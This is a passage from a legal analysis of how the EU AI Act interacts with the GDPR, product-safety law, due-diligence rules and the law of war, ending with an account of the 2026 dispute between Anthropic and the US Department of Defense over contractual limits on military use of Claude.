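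In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing it with a new Article 4a that covered these groups too, under a looser standard. The proposal went to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the extension in principle, because undetected bias may harm more people than the testing does. But it recommended keeping the strict necessity test and limiting the wider permission to sufficiently serious risks. The legislators adopted both points in substance.

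| Who wants to process the data | Article 10(5), 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Article 4a, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI | Not covered | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary, for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination |

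The EDPB and EDPS had also warned that the proposal left unclear whether the groups in the second row would have a duty to test for bias. The final text states that they have no such duty, so for them Article 4a is only an express permission to do what would otherwise be prohibited.

Article 4a, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets six conditions. The company must be unable to do the job effectively with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit re-use of the racial data and protect them with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). It must control and document access. No other party may receive or access the data. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed them.

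Taken literally, this last condition would stop the company from giving the data to an outside auditor. The wording is ambiguous, however, and a court could read "other parties" in Article 4a as excluding processors, because the GDPR distinguishes a "third party" from a "processor", which handles data on another organisation's behalf. The company could then hire an auditor that worked on its instructions.

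The relationship between Article 4a of the AI Act and the GDPR also needs interpretation. Article 4a adds its conditions to those of the GDPR, although the wording of Article 2(7) might suggest that it overrides the GDPR. Article 2(7) provides that the Act does not affect the GDPR, "without prejudice to" Article 4a. The two provisions are consistent if Article 4a only supplies the law that Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR calls for. The preamble to the AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) supports this reading, since it describes the safeguards in Article 4a as a way of complying with Article 9(2)(g). The EDPB and EDPS also say that the GDPR's conditions continue to apply in full.

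The company therefore still needs a legal ground for the processing under Article 6 of the GDPR. It must tell applicants what it is doing, collect no more than it needs, and normally assess the risks beforehand. Data-protection authorities will supervise it as well as AI regulators. Article 4a also does not oblige applicants to state their race. If too few of them do, the company may be unable to measure the gap, even though the law now allows it to try.

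The legislators made Article 4a apply before the high-risk duties begin, so that providers could lawfully prepare for them. In late 2025, Andrews's *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says* reported that the EDPS expected joint guidelines from the Commission and the EDPB by early 2026. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, they had not appeared by June, when an EDPB official said they would cover bias detection and give concrete examples. By early December there was still no sign of a published draft.

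The EDPB's guidance on other laws gives some idea of how regulators are likely to interpret the AI Act alongside the GDPR. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* (2025) announced its first joint guidelines with the Commission, which aimed to help regulators apply the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act coherently. In separate guidelines, the Board said that the GDPR and the Digital Services Act have equal rank and that regulators must interpret them compatibly. Public authorities that responded to those guidelines were concerned about conflicting enforcement, according to the EDPB's (2026) summary of 33 responses. The AI Act and the GDPR also have equal rank because both are EU regulations, so the same approach should apply.

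The GDPR may also change. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) noted in October that a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, was still going through the legislative process. The privacy campaign group noyb reported the same month that member states had backed a GDPR amendment, which it said would create "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*, 2026). A looser Article 9 could make Article 4a less important for developers, but until the change becomes law they have to meet the conditions of both texts.

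### A right to an explanation against trade secrecy

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice had to reconcile a person's right to an explanation with a company's trade secrets. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. When the customer asked for this information, Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more than it already had.

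"Meaningful information" could mean anything from a general description to the full algorithm, and the Court chose a meaning in between. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in terms that person can understand. A complex formula would not satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. For instance, Dun & Bradstreet could explain how a different payment history would have affected the score without revealing how it calculates scores.

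This reading removes much of the conflict, but an adequate explanation may still contain a trade secret. In that case, the company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian rule that normally denied access if it would endanger a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

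The first part of the judgment is a fairly pure example of harmonious interpretation. The second part is closer to an open choice between two interests, and the Court left authorities to make that choice case by case. A company can therefore comply with both laws, but it cannot always know beforehand how much it will have to disclose.

### Export controls against hiring discrimination

American companies that develop advanced chips must restrict access to some technology even inside their own offices. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a "foreign person" in the United States counts as an export to that person's country and may require a licence. The Immigration and Nationality Act, however, prohibits employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire. An employer that hired only US citizens to be sure of obeying the export rules would usually break the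 discrimination law.

The definitions largely remove this conflict. Under the export rules, "foreign person" does not include permanent residents, refugees or people who have received asylum. The discrimination law protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. A chip company can therefore hire an Iranian engineer who has asylum and share controlled technology with her without an export licence. If it rejects her because she is not a citizen, it breaks the discrimination law. For an Iranian engineer on a temporary work visa, the company may need a licence to share the technology, and the ban on citizenship discrimination does not apply. Other laws still forbid the company to reject that engineer simply for being of Iranian origin.

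In April 2023 the Justice Department published guidance along these lines. It also advised employers to keep their export checks separate from the check that every new employee is legally allowed to work. The discrimination law makes an exception for jobs where a law, regulation or government contract requires citizenship, so the employer can obey both rules.

The department sued SpaceX in August 2023. It alleged that between 2018 and 2022 the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and had refused to consider them. It also alleged that SpaceX had wrongly claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and permanent residents. SpaceX argued that the administrative court assigned to the case was unconstitutional, and a federal judge in Texas halted the proceedings that November. In February 2025 the department moved to drop the case. No court therefore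 ruled on whether SpaceX had misread the export rules, though their definition of a foreign person strongly supports the department's interpretation.

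## Giving priority to the more specific law

If a company cannot obey two laws at once, however they are interpreted, a court has to decide which one applies. Courts often prefer the more specific law, a principle called lex specialis. The principle is easy to apply when one law covers a small part of what the other covers. It is much harder to apply to the EU's AI Act and product-safety laws, so EU legislators have set the order of priority themselves, product by product.

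### How the principle works

Koskenniemi's study group devoted six of its conclusions to lex specialis, which it treats as a generally accepted principle whether the two rules are in one treaty, in two treaties or in custom. One case the group cites is *Gabriel* (2002), in which a German mail-order firm promised an Austrian customer a cash prize if he ordered goods, and then didn't pay. A European treaty had a general rule on where to sue over a contract and a special rule that let consumers sue at home. The Court of Justice applied the consumer rule because it was more specific, so the customer could sue in Austria.

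The group favors the special rule because it is more concrete and often fits the circumstances and the parties' intent better. It may also lead to a fairer result. These are only tendencies, and they give little support to a special rule that is badly drafted or was written for a different problem.

A specific rule can refine a general one or set it aside. Suppose a general law requires AI providers to test their systems "adequately", and a rule for X-ray software requires a test on 5,000 scans. The specific rule refines the general one by defining what counts as adequate, and both apply. Similarly, the law of war determines which killings in combat are "arbitrary" under human rights law. Now suppose the general law forbids providers from changing a system without a new assessment, which takes weeks, while the specific rule requires makers of X-ray software to install urgent security updates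 within a day. A company can't obey both, so the specific rule sets the general one aside for those updates.

Even then, the general law stays in force. It still guides the interpretation of the special rule and applies in full to whatever the special rule doesn't cover. In the example, the company would need a new assessment before extending the software to another disease. The group adds that if a specialised regime fails altogether, for instance because its institutions don't do their work, the general law applies again.

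A more specific law cannot override jus cogens, the few rules of international law from which states may never depart, such as the prohibition of torture. The general law may also prevail if applying the specific one would defeat the general law's purpose, upset its balance of rights and duties, or harm third parties who benefit from it. For example, patients are such third parties when a manufacturer and a regulator disagree about which law governs a medical device.

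The group declined to rank lex specialis against lex posterior, the principle that the later rule has priority, and said the choice depends on context. The US Supreme Court had to choose between the two principles in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). A 1934 statute gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a 1972 statute prohibited racial discrimination in federal employment. The Court upheld the older preference because Congress had shown no clear intention to repeal it. Without such an intention, a general statute does not displace a specific one, regardless of which was enacted first.

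### Why neither the AI Act nor device law is plainly more specific

One way to test which of two laws is more specific is to compare the cases they cover. If the second law covers every case the first does, and others too, the first is more specific. *Gabriel* was an easy case because every consumer contract is a contract.

AI systems and medical devices overlap, but neither category contains the other. A scalpel is a medical device without AI, a hiring system is AI but not a medical device, and AI software that reads X-rays to diagnose patients is both. Medical device law is specific to a type of product and the AI Act to a type of technology, so either can look like the more specific law, depending on whether a lawyer describes the software as a device that uses AI or as AI that diagnoses patients.

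A court could compare individual duties instead of whole laws. Device law has much more detailed rules on clinical evidence, and the AI Act has more detailed rules on bias in training data. But both laws have detailed rules on risk management, written with different harms in mind. With this approach, a manufacturer designing a product could not be sure which law a court would apply to each duty.

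The reasons behind the principle don't settle the question either, because each side can claim that its law suits the circumstances better. The European Parliament and Council maintain that the AI Act covers risks that product law misses. MedTech Europe replies that device law already has rigorous safety and performance requirements, and that the AI Act adds paperwork without raising the standard. The AI Act is seven years newer than the Medical Devices Regulation, but under the reasoning in *Mancari* that would matter little if device law were more specific, which is the point in dispute.

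### The two lists in the AI Act

The legislators avoided this problem by sorting product laws into two lists in Annex I to the AI Act. Section A includes the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B includes those on cars, trains and aircraft. An AI system can be classified as high-risk under either list, but the consequences are very different depending on which list covers the product.

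For products in Section A, the AI Act and the product law both apply in full, and neither has priority. Under Article 8(2), the provider is responsible for meeting every requirement of both, but it may include the testing and documentation for the AI Act in the procedures it already follows under the product law. Similar provisions cover risk management and quality management. The legislators presumed that a company could obey both laws and tried to reduce the cost of doing so.

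Article 2(2) exempts products in Section B from nearly all of the AI Act. The rule that classifies the system as high-risk still applies, as do an article on testing in real-world conditions and the closing provisions, most of which amend other laws. The Act's rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems, apply only once the product law includes the AI requirements. As worded, Article 2(2) excludes even the Act's list of prohibited practices. The product law therefore takes precedence over the general law, much as a special rule would under lex specialis.

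The AI Act still influences Section B products indirectly. For example, when the Commission writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. This duty is fairly weak because it has no deadline and the Commission could consider a requirement and then adopt a milder one.

### The negotiations over the AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone the high-risk duties because the technical standards and assessment bodies that companies needed were not ready. According to MedTech Europe, the proposal left the AI Act's requirements directly applicable to medical devices. The Parliament wanted to go further and voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move the two regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests to Section B, as Medical Device Network reported.

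techUK's *EU AI Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), an account by the British technology trade association, describes how this became the most contested part of the negotiations. The Parliament sought to move every law in Section A to Section B, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, resisted. Talks between them collapsed over the question on 28 April. The collapse put the whole package at risk, since without an agreement the first high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026.

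Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May that moved machinery to Section B and kept medical devices, diagnostic tests and radio equipment in Section A. MedTech Europe attributes the different treatment of industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. The split therefore seems to be partly the result of political bargaining, and it does not show that machinery law is more specific than device law.

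The Parliament adopted the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on whether standards were ready, but the legislators chose fixed dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for products.

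### What the Omnibus changed for products

The Commission has a stronger duty for machinery than for aircraft. It must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, stored logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, and they must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's.

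The Omnibus has no provision for the Commission missing the deadline. Under the study group's approach to failed regimes, the general law would then apply. But Article 2(2) exempts machinery from the AI Act's requirements whether or not the Commission has replaced them, so a robot maker would have to meet only the existing machinery rules. The legislators have replaced the usual fallback to general law with a duty on the Commission to set new requirements.

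For the laws that remain in Section A, a new Article 2(13) of the AI Act allows the Commission to limit particular duties if the product law offers equivalent or higher protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection. A court applying lex specialis would make a similar duty-by-duty comparison, but the Commission makes it in advance and for everyone. The second condition resembles the study group's warning about special rules that defeat the purpose of a general law.

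The operative text requires the Commission to use this power through delegated acts, though summaries differ on this. techUK refers to "delegated implementing acts", but EU law treats delegated acts and implementing acts as separate instruments. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for carrying out a law. Committees of national officials control the Commission's use of them, and the Parliament has no veto. Delegated acts supplement a law or amend its less essential parts, and either the Parliament or the Council can veto them. The Council, which wanted to keep medical devices under the AI Act, can therefore block an exemption it considers too generous, and so can the Parliament.

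The Commission must adopt these delegated acts by 2 August 2027. The Parliament and Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission acted on the last day and the objection period ran its full length, manufacturers would learn the final rules in early February 2028, six months before the duties start. Until then, they have to prepare to meet both laws in full, as the law firm Taylor Wessing advises.

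The power is also limited to Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act, which include the provider's duties on risk management, training data and human oversight. It doesn't cover Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers. So even if the Commission used the power broadly, a hospital would still have to assign trained people to oversee the X-ray software.

Under Article 42(3), an AI system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The legislators repeated this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act to make it more visible. It would help the maker of an internet-connected toy, but not the X-ray company, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices. A robot maker no longer needs it to comply with the AI Act, because that Act's cybersecurity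 requirements no longer apply directly to machinery.

The Omnibus also settles which assessment procedure applies to software that is high-risk on two grounds. For example, a program that ranks emergency patients can be both a medical device and one of the uses in Annex III. Its provider must follow the procedure in device law. The text is less clear about when the duties begin. On a literal reading, the Annex III classification means they begin on 2 December 2027, eight months earlier than for other medical devices.

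### An X-ray system and a robot

Comparing the X-ray software with an industrial robot that works beside people in a car factory shows the practical effect of the two sections. The robot's camera system stops the arm when anyone comes too close, and it continues to learn from its images.

| Step | X-ray software | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Product law | Medical Devices Regulation | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027 |
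| Outside assessment | Compulsory from risk class IIa | Compulsory, because the safety system learns |
| Status under the AI Act | High-risk | High-risk |
| Section of Annex I | A | B |
| Source of the AI requirements | The AI Act | The Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them |
| Start of the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 | By 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act duties for the user | Yes, for the hospital | None for the factory |

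Both companies begin by classifying the product. The X-ray system is high-risk because a notified body has to examine it, and Taylor Wessing notes that most AI-based medical devices are high-risk for the same reason. The only exceptions might be a narrow group of devices that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as some in class I.

The robot maker has to determine whether the AI is a "safety component". The camera system is one because it is meant to prevent injuries. A separate program that just plans faster arm movements would be one only if its failure would endanger people. The Omnibus added this distinction so that convenience features would not become high-risk just because they are inside a regulated machine. The robot maker also needs a notified body because the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment of safety systems that develop their own behaviour through machine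 learning.

Next, the X-ray company has to document how it meets both laws, but it can do so in one technical file and use its existing quality-management system. It has to show, for example, that the software detects tumours reliably, as device law requires, and that it has examined the training scans for bias, as the AI Act requires. The robot maker has one law to follow. Until standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation exist, it can rely on those written for the AI Act, and a machine that complies with them counts as meeting the corresponding machinery requirements.

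Each company then goes through a single assessment. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the notified body that examines the X-ray software under device law also checks the AI Act's requirements. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, stressed in May 2026 that the Omnibus had not changed this. The difficulty is finding a body with the right authorisation. Bodies already working under device law must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028, 18 months after the Omnibus's entry into force, and Team-NB expects that many may need an entirely new designation. The robot's notified body needs only its designation under machinery law.

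If the X-ray company sells the first unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the AI Act's high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exception may not help much with software that the company retrains often. For systems intended for public authorities, it also ends on 2 August 2030, which could affect sales to public hospitals.

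The duties for the two products differ most after the sale. The hospital is a deployer under the AI Act, so it must follow the instructions, monitor the software, keep its logs and tell its staff before it introduces a high-risk system at work. Article 2(2) removes all these duties for the factory, and the Commission's instructions for the Machinery Regulation don't include them. Workplace-safety and employment law still protect the factory workers, but they lose the AI Act's specific right to be informed about the system that controls when the robot stops.

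### Whether medical devices should stay under both laws

Industry groups have argued mainly about cost. DIGITALEUROPE, a lobby for technology companies, claimed in its press release *AI omnibus* (2026) that moving machinery to Section B saves a typical small or medium-sized firm "up to €600,000" in duplicated costs in the first year. It based the figure on a March 2025 study by the German AI Association, another industry body, and did not break it down. The figure is an interested party's maximum, not an average.

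DIGITALEUROPE described the saving as the end of "double conformity assessment", but Article 43(3) already combined the two assessments for products in Section A. Manufacturers will still have to pay for most of the same risk management and data checks once these become part of machinery law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by a French body that works on occupational risks, similarly describes the aim as reorganising the duties without eliminating them, and says the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The saving probably comes from avoiding duplicated paperwork and a second set of definitions.

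For medical devices, the industry's better argument is that parallel requirements cause delay. MedTech Europe says they could slow patients' access to new technology, and DIGITALEUROPE adds that manufacturers no longer choose to launch new devices in the EU first. If a shortage of authorised notified bodies held up a cancer-detection tool, some of the harm would fall on patients. However, a shift to Section B would not remove the need for assessors who understand AI, because someone would still have to check the requirements.

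Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and health policy, makes the opposite case in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). The group warned the Parliament in March that AI devices in Section B would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that come with it. Supporters of the move planned to copy the AI Act's requirements into device law, but the group argued that this would not close the gap.

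Team-NB argued instead that developers would have to meet the same requirements in either section, because the legislators would have transferred the AI Act's rules into device law. This is plausible if the Commission copies every requirement in time, and the legislators could require it to do so, as they now have for machinery. But Team-NB's argument covers only developers. The machinery provisions did not transfer users' duties, and if device law did the same, hospitals would lose their duties too. That seems a stronger reason for keeping medical devices in Section A than the risk that the Commission would copy the requirements poorly, which careful drafting could reduce.

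The question is still open, because the EU is revising device law separately. In December 2025, a month after it proposed the Omnibus, the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. The Commission would update device law's general safety requirements to take account of the AI Act, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, quoted an expert at the testing company TÜV SÜD who said that device law would then take precedence over the AI Act.

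The Parliament's public health committee has largely kept this proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December 2026. That day, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned in *Medizinprodukte* that this position would weaken AI safety requirements and reduce independent testing. Its members sell such tests, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The Parliament and Council still have to agree on a final text. The X-ray company therefore has to prepare for the AI Act's duties in 2028, even though legislators may still move many of them into device law.

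### A clause that writes lex specialis into EU law

EU legislators sometimes write the principle into a law but leave others to decide which rule is more specific. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires large companies to identify and address harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and among their business partners. Under Article 1(3) of the 2024 text, if the directive conflicts with another EU law with the same objectives and more extensive or more specific obligations, the other law prevails to the extent of the conflict.

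*The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), considers how giving priority to the more specific law would affect companies that sell high-risk AI. These companies might argue that the AI Act is the more specific law, so following its risk management rules also satisfies the directive. But the directive requires companies to consult the people they affect, including workers, and the AI Act has no equivalent duty for providers. BIICL suggests that the directive should arguably prevail on this point, and asks the European Commission to clarify which law is more specific.

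As with medical devices, the two laws overlap, but neither falls entirely within the other. The AI Act is more specific about the system, while the directive covers more of the company's business. Suppose a large company sells software that ranks job applicants. Under the AI Act, it has to check whether the software disadvantages Black applicants. Under the directive, it may also have to find out whether the contractors who label its training data mistreat their workers. The AI Act's risk-management rules cover only the risks posed by the system itself, so the company could comply with them and still know little about those contractors.

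However, a court may not need to decide which law is more specific, because the clause applies only if the two laws conflict. If the Court of Justice defined a conflict as strictly here as it did in *Wind Tre*, the company would have to check both its software and its contractors, since nothing prevents it from doing so. The clause would then give companies much less relief than its wording might suggest.

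The dispute will now affect fewer companies, because the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) narrowed the due-diligence rules in February 2026. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, an EU company now generally comes under the rules only if it has 5,000 employees and a turnover of €1.5 billion. A foreign company needs that turnover within the EU, regardless of its number of employees. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the duties begin on 26 July 2029. That is almost a year after the AI Act's rules for products begin and more than a year and a half after its rules for hiring software do.

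## Military AI under the law of war, human rights law and civilian AI rules

Courts first used lex specialis, the principle that the more specific law takes priority, to explain how human rights law applies in war. They now tend to apply human rights law and the law of war together. Legislators have excluded most military uses from AI-specific rules, so an army that uses AI has to obey human rights law and the law of war but very few rules written for AI.

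### When a state may kill

The law of war lets soldiers attack enemy fighters because of their status as fighters. Soldiers may bomb a camp without warning while the fighters are asleep, and on the usual view they need not try to capture anyone first. They may not target civilians unless the civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. An attack that kills civilians can still be lawful if the civilian harm the attackers expect is not excessive compared with the military advantage they expect.

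Under human rights law, the danger a person poses at that moment matters much more. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to use lethal force only when absolutely necessary, for example to defend someone from violence. Police who find an armed robber asleep have to arrest him. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has members worldwide, forbids states to kill anyone "arbitrarily".

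The law of war permits soldiers to shoot a sleeping enemy fighter, but human rights law seems to forbid it. This conflict is broad rather than strict, because the soldiers could obey both laws by holding their fire.

### From one law displacing the other to both applying

In the *Nuclear Weapons* proceedings, some states argued to the International Court of Justice (1996) that using nuclear weapons would violate the right to life in the Covenant. Others replied that the Covenant was for peacetime and did not mention war or weapons. In paragraph 25 of its opinion, the Court held that the Covenant continues to apply in war and that no state may suspend the right to life, even in an emergency. But it also held that only the law of war, as lex specialis, can determine whether a killing in combat is arbitrary and therefore violates that right.

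The same court gave human rights law a larger role in its 2004 opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. Israel had argued that its human rights treaties did not apply there. The court disagreed and said that some rights may belong only to the law of war, some only to human rights law, and some to both. It did not say which rights fall into which category. It again called the law of war lex specialis, but found that the wall breached both bodies of law. In a 2005 case between Congo and Uganda, it repeated the three possibilities but left out the reference to lex specialis.

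*Hassan v. United Kingdom* (2014) concerned Tarek Hassan, whom British troops captured in Iraq in April 2003, held in a camp for about a week and released. Article 5 of the European Convention lists the only grounds on which a state may detain people. Holding prisoners of war or dangerous civilians is not among them, but the Geneva Conventions allow both. The United Kingdom had not used the Convention's procedure for suspending some duties in an emergency (derogation). The European Court of Human Rights still found no breach, by 13 votes to 4. It read Article 5 as allowing detention under the Geneva Conventions, as long as an impartial body reviews each civilian's case soon after capture and frequently afterwards.

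This was systemic integration, as in *Oil Platforms*. The four dissenting judges objected that the list in Article 5 is exhaustive, so a state that wants to intern people should derogate openly. Their objection is partly persuasive, since the majority in effect added a ground to a closed list. But the majority also required a review that the detainee could rely on under the Convention.

The European Court then retreated in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), holding that the Convention largely did not cover the five days of active fighting in 2008 because neither side controlled an area amid the "chaos". Longobardo and Wallace (2022) found this reasoning unconvincing given the Court's earlier decisions.

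In July 2025 the Court changed its approach in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, which covered the conflict from 11 May 2014 to 16 September 2022, including the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. According to JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025), the Court held that sustained, organised attacks across a border can give a state enough authority over the victims for the Convention to apply. It also held that the law of war did not displace the Convention, which is never completely excluded. The Court now also applied the two laws in parallel to the right to life, and ruled expressly on whether Russia's conduct complied with the law of war (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Nakashidze (2025), in *Not Afraid of International Humanitarian Law Anymore*, sees this as the end of the Court's traditional caution.

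The violations listed by the European Court of Human Rights (2025) include indiscriminate attacks, torture and the execution of captured soldiers, all of which the law of war also forbids. The judgment did not test the hardest case, in which human rights law and the law of war conflict. A court would have to choose between them if a state killed a sleeping fighter, as the law of war permits, without having derogated from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A government can avoid this conflict by derogating first, since the Convention allows derogation for deaths from "lawful acts of war".

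### Recommending targets and selecting detainees

Suppose an army uses AI to identify fighters in a town of 20,000 adults, 200 of whom are fighters. The system correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 180 fighters and 198 civilians, so more than half of those flagged are civilians.

The law of war already forbids the army to treat this list as a target list. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. An officer would therefore have to check each name against other evidence. In the MH17 judgment, the European Court thought that whoever fired the missile had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but it still found a violation of the right to life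 because nobody had taken proper steps to identify the target.

After the attack, human rights law adds a duty to investigate deaths that may have been unlawful, and relatives can take the state to court. To comply, the army would need to record which version of the system it used, what data the system had and what the officer checked. Human rights law also matters more once the fighting stops. If the army controls the town and uses the same system while policing a demonstration, a correct match with a known fighter does not by itself entitle soldiers to shoot.

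The two laws are closer on detention. Suppose the army's system scores civilians in occupied territory by their phone contacts and recommends whom to intern. The Fourth Geneva Convention allows internment only for "imperative reasons of security", with a right of appeal and periodic review. *Hassan* requires the reviewing body to be impartial and its procedure fair. A score of 87 out of 100 alone would hardly satisfy either law, because the detainee could not contest it and the reviewers could not tell whether it was right. The army would need to provide the evidence behind the score.

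An army may hold members of the enemy's forces as prisoners of war without showing that each is dangerous. A reliable match with the enemy's personnel records might be enough, although a tribunal must decide if someone's status is in doubt. *Hassan* covers only conflicts between states, so a European government that used the same system against rebels at home would need one of the grounds in Article 5, or a derogation.

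### Excluding military uses from AI law

A legislature can avoid a conflict by not applying its new law to a field that another law governs. Under Article 2(3), the EU AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it also applies to a private contractor that runs a system for the army. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market, if people in the EU use the output exclusively for those purposes.

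Recital 24 deals with dual-use systems, which have both military and civilian uses. If someone uses a military system, even temporarily, for other purposes, such as civilian, humanitarian, law-enforcement or public-security ones, the Act applies and the user must make sure the system complies. The detention software would therefore come under the Act if the army passed it to the police. It might be illegal, because the Act prohibits systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of that person.

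The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, has two exclusions. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. Article 3(2) is a weaker exclusion that lets states choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

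Neither exclusion removes the older duties. The European Convention on Human Rights is also a Council of Europe treaty, and in 2025 its court applied it to missile attacks. The exclusions do free armies from the preventive duties in AI law, such as testing training data and keeping technical documentation before anyone uses the system. Human rights courts usually become involved only after someone has died or lost their freedom. The EU's legislators were right that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force, but international law has no detailed equivalent of these preventive duties.

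### The X-ray system in an army hospital

The table uses the X-ray software from the earlier example to show when civilian duties apply again. It assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices have begun to apply.

| Situation | The company | The user |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells an army-only version, and army doctors use it on wounded soldiers | No duties under the Act | No duties under the Act |
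| The company sells the same product to the army and a civilian hospital | Must comply | The hospital must comply; the army need not |
| The army uses its army-only version to treat flood victims | No duties at the time of sale | The army must make sure that the system complies |
| The army borrows the hospital's system for a field hospital at the front | Must comply, because it sold the system for civilian use | The army need not comply |

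The third situation is the most difficult. The army would have to show, for instance, that someone had checked the training scans for bias, but only the company has those scans. If the company never prepared the documentation, the army could hardly produce it during a flood. An army that expects to help in disasters would do better to buy the civilian version or require the same documentation in its contract.

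The boundary of the military exclusion is also unclear. Army hospitals in several countries treat civilians in peacetime, and on the recital's reasoning the Act applies to AI used in that care. AI used to treat a soldier who broke an arm playing football is harder to classify, because neither Article 2(3) nor the recital defines a military purpose. A recital is not binding in itself, but the word "exclusively" in the article supports a narrow exclusion.

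### Reviews of new weapons

The weapons review is the closest military counterpart to the AI Act's assessments. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review covers any rule of international law that binds the state, so it can include human rights treaties as well as the law of war. For a drone that chooses its own targets, reviewers would ask whether it can distinguish fighters from civilians in the places where the army plans to use it.

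Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds only parties to the Protocol. The United States has never ratified it, although its Defense Department reviews weapons under its own policy. Under Article 36, a state reviews its own weapons, chooses its own procedure and need not publish the result. By contrast, an outside body must examine X-ray software.

The wording of Article 36 is hard to apply to software. A government could argue that a system that recommends targets to an officer is not a weapon because it does not fire anything. The better view is that the system is part of a "method of warfare" if it affects which people the army attacks, but states do not all accept this. Software that selects detainees or ranks casualties fits the text even less well. Retraining a system after its review can also change how it behaves. Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but does not specify how much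 a system must change before it counts as new.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

AI legislation generally doesn't cover military uses, so a supplier's contract may contain the only limits written specifically for AI. In 2026 a dispute over such limits reached two American courts. The parties were Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

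The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

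On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Department had relied on two statutes with different routes to judicial review.

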